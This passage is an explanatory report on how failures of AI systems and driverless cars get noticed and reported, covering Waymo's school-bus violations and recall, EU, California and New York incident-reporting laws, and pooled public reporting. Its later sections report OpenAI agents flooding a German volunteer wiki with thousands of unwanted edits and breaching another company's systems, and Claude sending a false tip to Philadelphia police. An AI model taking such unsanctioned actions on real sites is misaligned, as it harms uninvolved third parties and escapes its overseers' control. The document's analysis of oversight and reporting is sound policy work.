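An unchanged model can serve as a reference. Suppose the share of people who reject a chatbot's answers rises from 15% to 25% over three months. If rejections of an unchanged model rise by 5 points in the same period, users' higher standards probably explain about half of the increase, and the company should look for another cause of the rest. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models that had not changed. Rejections had risen significantly for 17 of them, by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18. Subtracting the trend in votes on other models reduced the average to 0.19 points a month.

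The method works because rising standards affect every model gradually, while a fault usually starts on a particular date and affects particular models or machines. Complaints that record the time and the model are therefore much more useful than a poll.

Outsiders can also check whether a model has changed without relying on anyone's opinion. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services, which recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next tokens. A sudden shift in these probabilities suggests the provider has changed something. The checks found 37 suspected changes in just over four months. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers said they could not share details.

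Such a shift doesn't show that the answers have got worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out that new training, different hardware or a routing error can all change a model's output. Checks like these could also have missed the decline in Claude Code in 2026. The problems were in the software around the model, and Anthropic says that the API, which other companies' programs use to connect to Claude, was unaffected.

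An outside group called Marginlab avoids this problem by running 50 programming tasks through Claude Code every day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change must reach about 13.8 points to be statistically significant in one day's results, or 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 tasks). The instruction to write shorter answers was in place for four days, or 200 tasks, which would put the threshold at about 7 points, so the tracker would probably have missed a 3% drop. A user may expose such a fault on the first day by sending in one conversation that engineers can reproduce.

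## Waymo: a school district's cameras against a good safety record

Most of the people who complained about ChatGPT and Claude had chosen to use them. Waymo's driverless taxis also affect people who have never ridden in one, such as children getting off a school bus.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a much better official metric than a count of thumbs-up clicks. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. It reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (about three, against an expected 58) and 82% fewer that caused any injury.

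| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

These figures include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. That may explain the last row, since even a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

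Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals. They take human crash rates from police records in the same counties, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because 32% of these crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, which favours Waymo, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The researchers cannot adjust for the time of day, and their human average includes drunk drivers and drivers of old cars. A study with the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo with drivers of recent cars, which is a tougher test, and still found 90% fewer injury claims.

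Outsiders have been favourable too. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who spent weeks analysing the data up to mid-2025, found 91% fewer serious crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025). David Zuby, the research chief of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praised Waymo for publishing enough detail to support independent research. But Slotkin used Waymo's own data, and praising the company's openness is different from vouching for its results.

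The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but it doesn't yet show whether they kill fewer. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* puts deaths on American roads at about 44,000 a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is about one death per 73 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had never been in a fatal crash, the rule of three would only put their death rate below one per 90 million miles.

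### Nineteen videos

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one media report and no complaints from the public. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought there had probably been other cases.

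The news from Atlanta prompted the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD), in Texas, to search its own footage. Its bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But cameras on its buses film any vehicle that passes while the red lights are flashing and the stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side, is extended. A contractor, BusPatrol, screens the videos, and if the district's police confirm a violation, the vehicle's owner gets a $300 fine. The police check matters because BusPatrol recovers its costs from the fines and so has a reason to find violations. The timing was also lucky, since only about 300 of the district's 551 buses had cameras the year before, according to FOX 7 Austin's *All Austin ISD buses will have stop-arm cameras for 2025-26 school year*.

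The cameras had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Children were visible in seven of the 22 videos that a local television station later counted, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*.

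In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said the company "disagreed with our risk assessment".

### A recall that did not end the problem

Four days after the letter, NHTSA's Tanya Topka (2025) emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop driving at those times and whether it had a fix. On 10 December the company recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

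Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to software released in August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo had designed its cars to get out of the way of buses. With the new software, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo says its own monitoring picked up a case on 22 September, its engineers found the cause in October, and it updated every car between 5 and 17 November.

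If so, Waymo did not need Austin's letter to find the fault. The videos mattered more afterwards, because they showed that the fix had not solved the problem. The district had already said this in its letter, citing five violations after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that updates were in place. These were weak evidence because they all happened before Waymo had finished updating its cars. But the cameras recorded at least seven more violations between 1 December and 25 March, when every car had the new software.

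One reason may be that the violations came from more than one fault. Waymo linked only 12 fines to the fault it recalled, which leaves at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations unexplained. The violation on 12 January looks like a different fault, though the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has not yet determined its cause. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

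The NTSB began its investigation in January 2026. Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* on 2,895 vehicles to determine whether a recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update.

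The fix may have helped, even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. In Austin, known violations fell from 1.5 a week to seven in about four months. NHTSA's count includes incidents outside Austin and may cover many more months after the fix than before it. The total is confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time. By early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced whether the fix was adequate.

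### Why the crash figures missed it

Waymo's metric counts harms, but an illegal pass is a hazard, which makes harm more likely but usually causes none. None of the Waymo cars in Austin's videos hit anyone, so the violations didn't affect the company's crash rate. Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries over 21 million miles in Austin, and would expect human drivers to have three or four over the same distance.

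Suppose driverless cars illegally pass a school bus once every 500,000 miles, and one pass in 10,000 seriously injures a child. The cars would then seriously injure a child in this way once every

500,000 × 10,000 = 5 billion miles

That would take 24 years at four million miles a week, roughly what Waymo was driving in early 2026. Over the same distance, Waymo's cars would have about 55 other serious crashes at their current rate, so one more would not stand out. But they would also pass 10,000 buses illegally, and cameras could reveal the problem within weeks.

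The actual risk of a death per illegal pass is much lower than one in 10,000. A one-day count by bus drivers in 36 states and Washington, DC, suggests about 43.5 million illegal passes a year nationwide. Other vehicles killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023, or 3.6 a year, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Even if all those deaths involved illegal passes, that would be one death for every 12 million passes.

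Counting hazards therefore gives a much earlier warning, but it doesn't show how much a precaution is worth. In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 400,000 miles a week in Austin. If a quarter of those miles fell within the hours the district wanted Waymo to stop, and human drivers drove them instead, the pause would cause nearly one extra serious crash a year at the crash rates Waymo publishes for Austin. At 1.5 illegal passes a week, about one pass in 90 would have to seriously injure a child for the passes to do as much harm as the pause.

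On these figures, Waymo had a good reason to refuse. But the figures are based on the assumptions that all its passengers would have switched to other cars, and that a car that misjudges school buses is otherwise as safe as usual. They also don't account for who bears the risk: Waymo's passengers get a safer ride, while the danger falls on children who never chose to be near the car. And the law doesn't exempt human drivers with good records from stopping for school buses.

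### Human drivers pass buses too

Waymo's main defence was that human drivers make illegal passes far more often. Austin's cameras caught about 8,000 illegal passes between mid-August and 10 February, and only 25 were by Waymo cars.

Jim Harris, who wrote the School Transportation News article, replied that Waymo had just over 100 cars in Austin, among 2.1 million vehicles in the area. There was one violation for every four Waymo cars and one for every 263 other vehicles, so he concluded that Waymo was 65 times worse. But a taxi is on the road all day, so it covers more miles than an ordinary car. If an ordinary car covers 12,000 miles a year, the area's other drivers committed about one violation per 1.6 million miles. Waymo had driven 15.8 million miles in Austin by the end of March 2026, including miles driven before the school year, so its cars committed at least one per 630,000 miles.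 By mile, Waymo was at least two and a half times worse. Even that comparison may be unfair to Waymo, because many of the area's other drivers were nowhere near an Austin ISD bus.

Pickford instead compared Waymo with human drivers. About 98% of drivers fined in the first semester were not fined again, while Waymo kept reoffending. This doesn't show that people learn from fines, because fewer than one vehicle in 250 was fined at all, so few would be fined twice even if the first fine had no effect. But it is reasonable to treat Waymo's cars as one driver, because they run the same software. A fault in one car is probably present in all of them, and Waymo can correct the whole fleet in two weeks.

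The best way to compare Waymo with human drivers would be the share of encounters with a stopped school bus that end in an illegal pass. Waymo said in December 2025 that its updated cars did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo's recall report says that its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but gives no rate for either group. In a letter of 3 December, NHTSA (2025) asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would supply the denominator needed to calculate Waymo's rate.

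### Why the regulator acted

The evidence in most investigations of this kind includes complaints from drivers. Anyone can report a fault in their car to NHTSA, whose staff look for patterns in these complaints and in manufacturers' reports. If they find a pattern, they can open an investigation and demand the company's records. But a driverless car has no driver to complain, and the one that passed the bus on 12 January had no passengers either.

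The school district could fill this gap because its evidence needed little interpretation. Austin's videos showed what each car had done and when, and passing a stopped school bus is illegal in every state, so the district did not have to prove that anyone had been hurt. Residents of Woburn, by contrast, had to connect an illness with water their children had drunk years before. Allan Brooks had a record of what ChatGPT had told him that was as complete as the district's, but he sent it to a help desk, while the district had its own police and lawyers. NHTSA could also fine Waymo up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer the agency's questions. Developers of AI models have only recently begun to face legal duties to report serious incidents.

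Even so, the district could not make Waymo stop. The fines for all the known violations would come to about $8,000, a trivial amount for Waymo. Without the cameras, the district would have had nothing to send, because its bus drivers had not reported any cases.

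## Incident-reporting laws: who must report, and who may

The officials who questioned Waymo could already demand records from any carmaker. Makers of AI models have been legally required to report serious incidents only since August 2025 in the European Union and January 2026 in California. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

All three laws require companies to report incidents, but they differ in what they offer the person harmed. Imagine a woman with bipolar disorder who talks to a chatbot every night for six weeks. It persuades her to stop taking her medication, and she spends a month in hospital. Once she is well, she wants to get the transcript to an official who can make the company change the chatbot.

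### What companies must report in the EU

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* lists them: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A month in hospital is surely serious harm to health, but it would be harder to show that the chatbot led to it, because people with bipolar disorder sometimes stop their medication without encouragement.

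Article 55 applies to *general-purpose models with systemic risk*, which are the most capable models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act presumes a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The makers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The only deadline in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* is "without undue delay".

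The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets the exact deadlines. Companies can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it.

| What the model was involved in | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
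| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health (mental or physical), property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model was a cause. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

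These deadlines only help if the company learns of the harm, so the Code requires companies to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Companies must also consider other methods, such as anonymous reporting channels and watching public forums for patterns in how people use the model, but they don't have to adopt any particular one.

The Code asks companies to tell people about direct reporting channels "if available", so a company with only a general help desk could argue that it has no such channel to tell them about. This is a weaker promise to users than the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) suggests, which summarises the Code as enabling users and third parties to report "through clear channels".

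The Code also covers *near misses*, situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A company doesn't have to report a near miss separately, but it can have to update its model's safety report because of one. When it reports a serious incident, it must include any near misses that seem connected. Under a rule like this, Waymo would not have had to report its illegal passes of school buses until a child was hurt.

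### High-risk systems have to wait

Article 73 covers makers of *high-risk systems*, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, they must report within 15 days of becoming aware of a serious incident, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days if it disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. The authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures. Hennis (2026) explains in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that if an employer or bank using such a system identifies a serious incident, it must tell the system's maker first and then the authorities.

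None of this is in operation yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for guidance on reporting. It published a draft on 26 September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

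The amendments also changed where some reports will go. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office. The office will then pass the information to the country where the company or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm happened.

### A complaint from Lisbon

Suppose the woman lives in Lisbon and writes to the company. If someone there reads the transcript and suspects that the chatbot contributed to her illness, the company has 15 days to tell the AI Office. But her message may go to a help desk, as Allan Brooks's did, and get no further. The Code doesn't specify whether a company becomes aware of an incident when a support worker opens an email about it.

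She can also complain to the authorities herself. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain. The authorities must take complaints into account, but Article 85 does not entitle her to a decision.

The AI Office takes complaints through a web form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*. The form covers chatbots built by the same company as the underlying model, so it would cover hers. But it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, and Article 55 contains the duties to assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. She therefore can't use it to complain that the company failed to report what happened to her.

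She would have to argue that the company broke some other rule. The best candidate is Article 5, which bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. A chatbot that agrees too readily with its users may not fit that description. An official would probably accept that she was harmed but find no breach of a rule she is allowed to complain about.

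If the official did see a breach, the AI Office could act on it before opening a formal investigation. Under the amendments published by the Council of the EU (2026), it can begin using its powers after a complaint. It can inspect a company's offices and order the company to explain its system and preserve records.

Others can use reporting channels that she can't. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets a company that builds products on someone else's model complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A start-up whose app runs on the same model could therefore complain that the model's maker had not reported her case. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to the company.

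The woman has to give her name, which may put her off if her evidence is a transcript about her mental illness. The AI Office promises to treat complaints confidentially. But PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that in the channel for companies, the accused company can see the file, and the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing the file.

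If the chatbot came from a small company using someone else's model, she would normally complain to a national authority instead. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a contact point for only eight of the 27 member states, and Portugal was not one of them.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires companies to report *critical safety incidents*. One kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve particular behaviour by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

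Some smaller events count too. A company must report if someone dies or is injured after it loses control of a model, or after someone steals or tampers with the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It must also report a model that deceives the company to get round its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

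New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and rewrote it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, but with a much shorter deadline.

| | EU, Article 55 and the Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Calculations used in training | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Reports go to | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
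| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of annual worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's deadline falls to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury. The state's fines are small for the companies concerned. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million.

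California is more open than the EU in one respect, because its law requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. If the woman lived in Sacramento, she could send her report directly to the office. But she would have to explain why her case was a critical safety incident, which would be difficult. The company had not obviously lost control of the chatbot, and one person's illness is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The law requires the office to review reports from companies but only allows it to review those from the public, so it could lawfully leave hers unread.

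Ten thousand similar reports would not change this, because the 50-person threshold applies to a single incident and the law has no provision for adding up separate illnesses.

In Albany, she would have nobody to report to under the RAISE Act until January. New York's reporting mechanism also appears to be open to the public, but her complaint would still have to meet much the same definition as in California.

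### The German wiki

Two events in 2026 show what these laws do when the first people affected are not users. In May and June, OpenAI's *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, made more than 15,000 edits (about 250 a day) to DseWiki, a German programming site run by volunteers.

*OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the wiki's moderators were deleting the agents' pages in June, so the affected people had noticed within weeks that something was wrong. Yet the article also says that nobody noticed until late August, when two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits. Some of the agents had signed themselves with names such as "OpenAIResearcher", although a moderator might reasonably have taken that for a joke.

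Reuters broke the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Two members of Congress had asked OpenAI about similar cases after its agents breached another company's systems in July, and one said OpenAI had refused to answer.

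On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki. It would not say when the report arrived, or under which article OpenAI had filed it.

OpenAI may not have had to report the wiki incident. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that it fits none of the four outcomes in Article 3(49). Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, no published account points to a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and a flood of unwanted pages on a mostly dormant site is hardly serious harm to property. This is not an official ruling, but it is a natural reading of the text.

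Without the date of OpenAI's report, outsiders can't tell whether the law achieved anything. If OpenAI reported in July, European officials knew about the wiki well before journalists did, but if it reported on 6 September, they had already learned of it from Reuters. If the Code's 15-day deadline applied and OpenAI had known for three weeks when the story appeared, a report sent after publication would have been at least six days late.

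A moderator who wanted to report the agents would have had much the same trouble as the woman in Lisbon. OpenAI's duties on incidents come from Article 55, and the public cannot use the Commission's form to complain about breaches of that article. An OpenAI employee who knew about the wiki could have used the anonymous whistleblower tool, but the moderators could not.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. California's rule on deceptive models comes closest, but it would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether they had.

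### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some run by US government agencies, on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

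None of the three laws seems to have required Anthropic to tell anyone. The tip ended up marked as spam, so it caused no serious harm, and it was unrelated to any catastrophic risk. It still looks like a near miss, because detectives who believed a false tip could have wasted time on it or suspected an innocent person. The police had good reason to want to know sooner, even though the law gave them no right to be told.

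Reports from the people affected would probably not have exposed this case. The police had only one bad tip, sent through a website that anyone could use, whereas DseWiki's moderators could see thousands of strange pages. Anthropic was in a much better position to find the case because it could look up what Claude had done.

### Should anyone be able to report?

The best argument for taking reports only from companies is that users might send more than officials could handle. In a given week, 560,000 ChatGPT users may show signs of psychosis or mania. If one in a hundred of them reported it and an official spent two hours on each report, handling this one harm from one chatbot would take 11,200 hours a week, or 280 full-time staff.

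But an agency can learn from reports without investigating every one. Like the staff of VAERS, an AI regulator could closely investigate only the serious cases. It could count the other complaints by product and date, look for a sudden rise after an update, and read a sample. This would take far fewer than 280 people, although someone would still have to check whether publicity had caused the rise.

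Companies file fewer reports, but each can contain much more information. Under the Code, a report should include the dates, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and eventually an analysis of the cause, including what the user and the model wrote. A member of the public could rarely provide all of this.

The weakness is that the company decides whether an event is serious enough to report. Reporting may bring bad publicity and lawsuits, and officials may never learn about a case the company leaves out. A regulator that receives no reports from a company can't tell whether nothing has gone wrong or the company hasn't looked hard enough. Reports may also come late even if the company is honest, because the deadline starts only when it becomes aware of the event. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI four months after his death. In a similar case in the EU today, the company might first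 learn of the death from the lawsuit, and its ten-day reporting deadline would start then.

Company reporting is also badly suited to harm that is spread thinly over many people. Suppose that 1,000 of a chatbot's users would go to hospital with mania in a year anyway, and the chatbot raises the number to 1,200. It has put 200 people in hospital. But for any one of the 1,200, if nothing else distinguishes their cases, the probability that the chatbot was responsible is only 200/1,200, or 17%. If a harm is R times as common with a product as without it, this probability is

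(R − 1)/R

The probability that the product caused a given case reaches 50% only when the product doubles the risk. RotaShield made bowel obstruction about 30 times as likely in the days after the first dose, so for a baby who fell ill then, the probability was about 97%. The chatbot makes harm only 1.2 times as likely, so the probability is about 17%. If "reasonable likelihood" means more likely than not, the company could study all 1,200 cases conscientiously and report none of them.

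Only pooled data could reveal the 200 extra cases. A separate California law on companion chatbots, passed in 2025, takes a small step toward pooling. From July 2027, it requires operators to tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Officials could then add up the referrals, but the total would leave out people whose chatbot never detected a crisis.

Companies have better arguments for keeping reports confidential. A report may contain someone's medical history or describe a security weakness that others could exploit, and companies may tell officials more if they know competitors won't read the report. The EU treats information obtained under Article 55 as confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law but must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting in 2027. As the wiki shows, secrecy keeps the public from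 checking whether a company met its deadline. The Commission could solve that problem by publishing only the date of each report.

Liability gives companies another reason to say little. Hennis notes that the Code describes a report as "not an admission of wrongdoing", which should make it easier to report a doubtful case. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, compares this to the EU's rules on data breaches, where reporting does not automatically lead to a penalty, but warns that the principle may not hold in practice. Even if a report is not an admission, a victim's lawyer may learn from it which records to request.

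These are good reasons to limit what officials publish and to let companies report without admitting fault. They don't justify refusing reports from the public, because the public and companies notice different problems. DseWiki's moderators could have reported the agents in June if they had had somewhere to send a report, while only Anthropic was likely to find the tip in Philadelphia. Officials could accept reports of any harm, count them all, and keep the short deadlines for serious incidents.

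After the wiki story, OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for disclosing such events and promised to publish its own framework. Johnston thinks voluntary disclosure is not enough and wants to expand the laws so that the public learns of the next incident, whichever company is responsible. Pat Ryan, one of the members of Congress who had questioned OpenAI, promised hearings if the Democrats won the House. They won it in November and take control in January 2027.

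## Proposals for pooling public reports about AI

Dai and colleagues proposed aggregated individual reporting (AIR), which would add up the smaller harms that California's incident law leaves separate. People affected by an AI system would describe particular experiences with it. An administrator would pool the descriptions, work out how the system was behaving, and act if certain patterns appeared.

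In one of the paper's examples, a non-profit group collects reports from people denied loans by a bank's algorithm, along with their demographic details. If the algorithm seems to reject financially healthy Black applicants more often than others, the group can use the evidence to start a discrimination case. In another example, OpenAI collects transcripts from ChatGPT's users and restores an earlier model if the transcripts show widespread and dangerous flattery. Users' families could also report, as could people like DseWiki's moderators, who never chose to deal with OpenAI's agents. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system like this in mainstream use for AI.

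Every report has to concern the same system, because nobody could tell what to fix from a pattern in complaints about "AI" in general. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a standard report form whose fields include the system's name, how people were using it, whom the incident affected and what might have contributed to it. A patient or a loan applicant could fill in much of this, but few could complete the field for the model's type and architecture.

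### Why separate complaints are not enough

People already test AI systems together on social media, a practice researchers call *everyday algorithm auditing*. In September 2020 a PhD student, Colin Madland, noticed that Twitter's photo cropping seemed to select Madland's face over a Black colleague's. Other users uploaded tall pictures with Barack Obama at one end and Mitch McConnell at the other, and the crop seemed to select McConnell whichever end he was at. Twitter removed the cropping algorithm in May 2021.

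*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) analysed 17,984 tweets from this case and three others. Most participants posted only once. Tweets that spread the news or expressed outrage seemed more effective at getting a response than tweets that offered evidence.

This makes social media a poor guide to which complaints deserve an investigation. From May 2020, users of Portrait AI, an app that turns selfies into old-fashioned paintings, complained that it made people of colour look white. The story attracted little press. An apology and a promise to fix the problem appeared in the app's description, but users were still reporting it in January 2022. By contrast, when the well-known programmer David Heinemeier Hansson tweeted that Apple's credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, New York's financial regulator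 announced an investigation within days. About a year and a half later, it found no illegal discrimination.

An official complaints system can also fail to turn patterns in complaints into enforcement or new laws. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from studying the complaints together.

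Suppose a bank wrongly charges 10,000 customers a $35 fee. Two hundred complain, and the bank refunds them all. It has then resolved every complaint but still holds $343,000 in wrongful fees. Anyone who read the complaints together would see that the bank had a faulty system, but a process that handles them one at a time gives nobody that job.

### Who should run it

The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a charity or a regulator. Dai and colleagues point out that each has different information and powers.

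| Administrator | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reports, total use, logs and the dates of updates | The system itself |
| Customer, such as a hospital | Reports and its own records | Whether and how its staff use the system |
| Outside body | Little beyond the reports | Nothing directly, but it can use publicity, lawsuits or legal powers |

A developer has the strongest reasons to define the problem narrowly or ignore the findings, while an outside body has less reason to protect the product. A customer is somewhere in between, because it wants the product to work but can stop paying for it.

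### A hospital system's AI scribes

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines reports from one customer of Abridge, an AI scribe that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. The customer, a large American hospital system, let its doctors comment on each draft. Between June 2024 and October 2025, the doctors used Abridge in 50,123 appointments and commented on 467 of them (0.93%). Only 55 of the 470 doctors wrote any comments.

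The researchers grouped the comments with software that turns each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Comments about similar things get similar numbers, so the software can group them without anyone choosing the categories in advance. The first attempt produced some useless groups, including one that consisted of the single word "comprehensive", and left 148 comments ungrouped, even though they clearly included safety problems. The researchers removed 77 comments unrelated to safety and ran the software again on the other 390.

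| Subject of the comments | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Medication names, doses and instructions | 72 | 18.5% |
| Sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% |
| Wording, names and references to patients | 61 | 15.6% |
| Faults in the patient's history, diagnosis or treatment plan | 60 | 15.4% |
| Missing or poor accounts of discussions | 59 | 15.1% |
| Statements attributed to the wrong person | 37 | 9.5% |
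| Formatting and organisation | 34 | 8.7% |

Not all of these mistakes are dangerous, but a wrong dose in a patient's record could be. The comments are good evidence that the scribe makes such mistakes. The hospital also learned from them where to look, which it could not have learned from an overall accuracy score.

The sleep medicine group suggests that the scribe performs poorly on sleep disorders, but most of the group's comments seem to come from one sleep specialist who commented very often. The researchers tried to correct for this by keeping at most ten comments from each doctor. A sleep group still appeared, with 13 comments, so at least three came from other doctors. The specialist may have been unusually persistent about a problem that colleagues also had.

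The limit of ten comments per doctor also had a drawback. For each of the five doctors who had written more than ten, the researchers kept the ten comments closest to that doctor's average. This would tend to discard the most unusual comments, which may be the first signs of a new fault.

Some of the 415 doctors who didn't comment may have had no trouble, but others may have corrected mistakes without reporting them. There were 72 comments about medication, or about one for every 700 appointments. If doctors commented on one medication error in 20, the scribe made such an error about once in every 35 appointments.

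If the hospital had recordings of the appointments, it could find out by checking a random sample of notes against them. If reviewers found medication errors in 10 of 500 notes, about 1,000 of the notes from all the appointments would have such errors. A charity that had only the doctors' comments could not do this check.

A hospital can warn its doctors about the errors and press the supplier to fix them, but only the supplier can change the software. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how Canvas Medical used 107 comments on its own scribe, Hyperscribe. One doctor reported that when a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, Hyperscribe recorded them as hers. The team found that the scribe's instructions for telling speakers apart were vague, rewrote them, and switched to better speech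 recognition. Complaints of this kind fell significantly.

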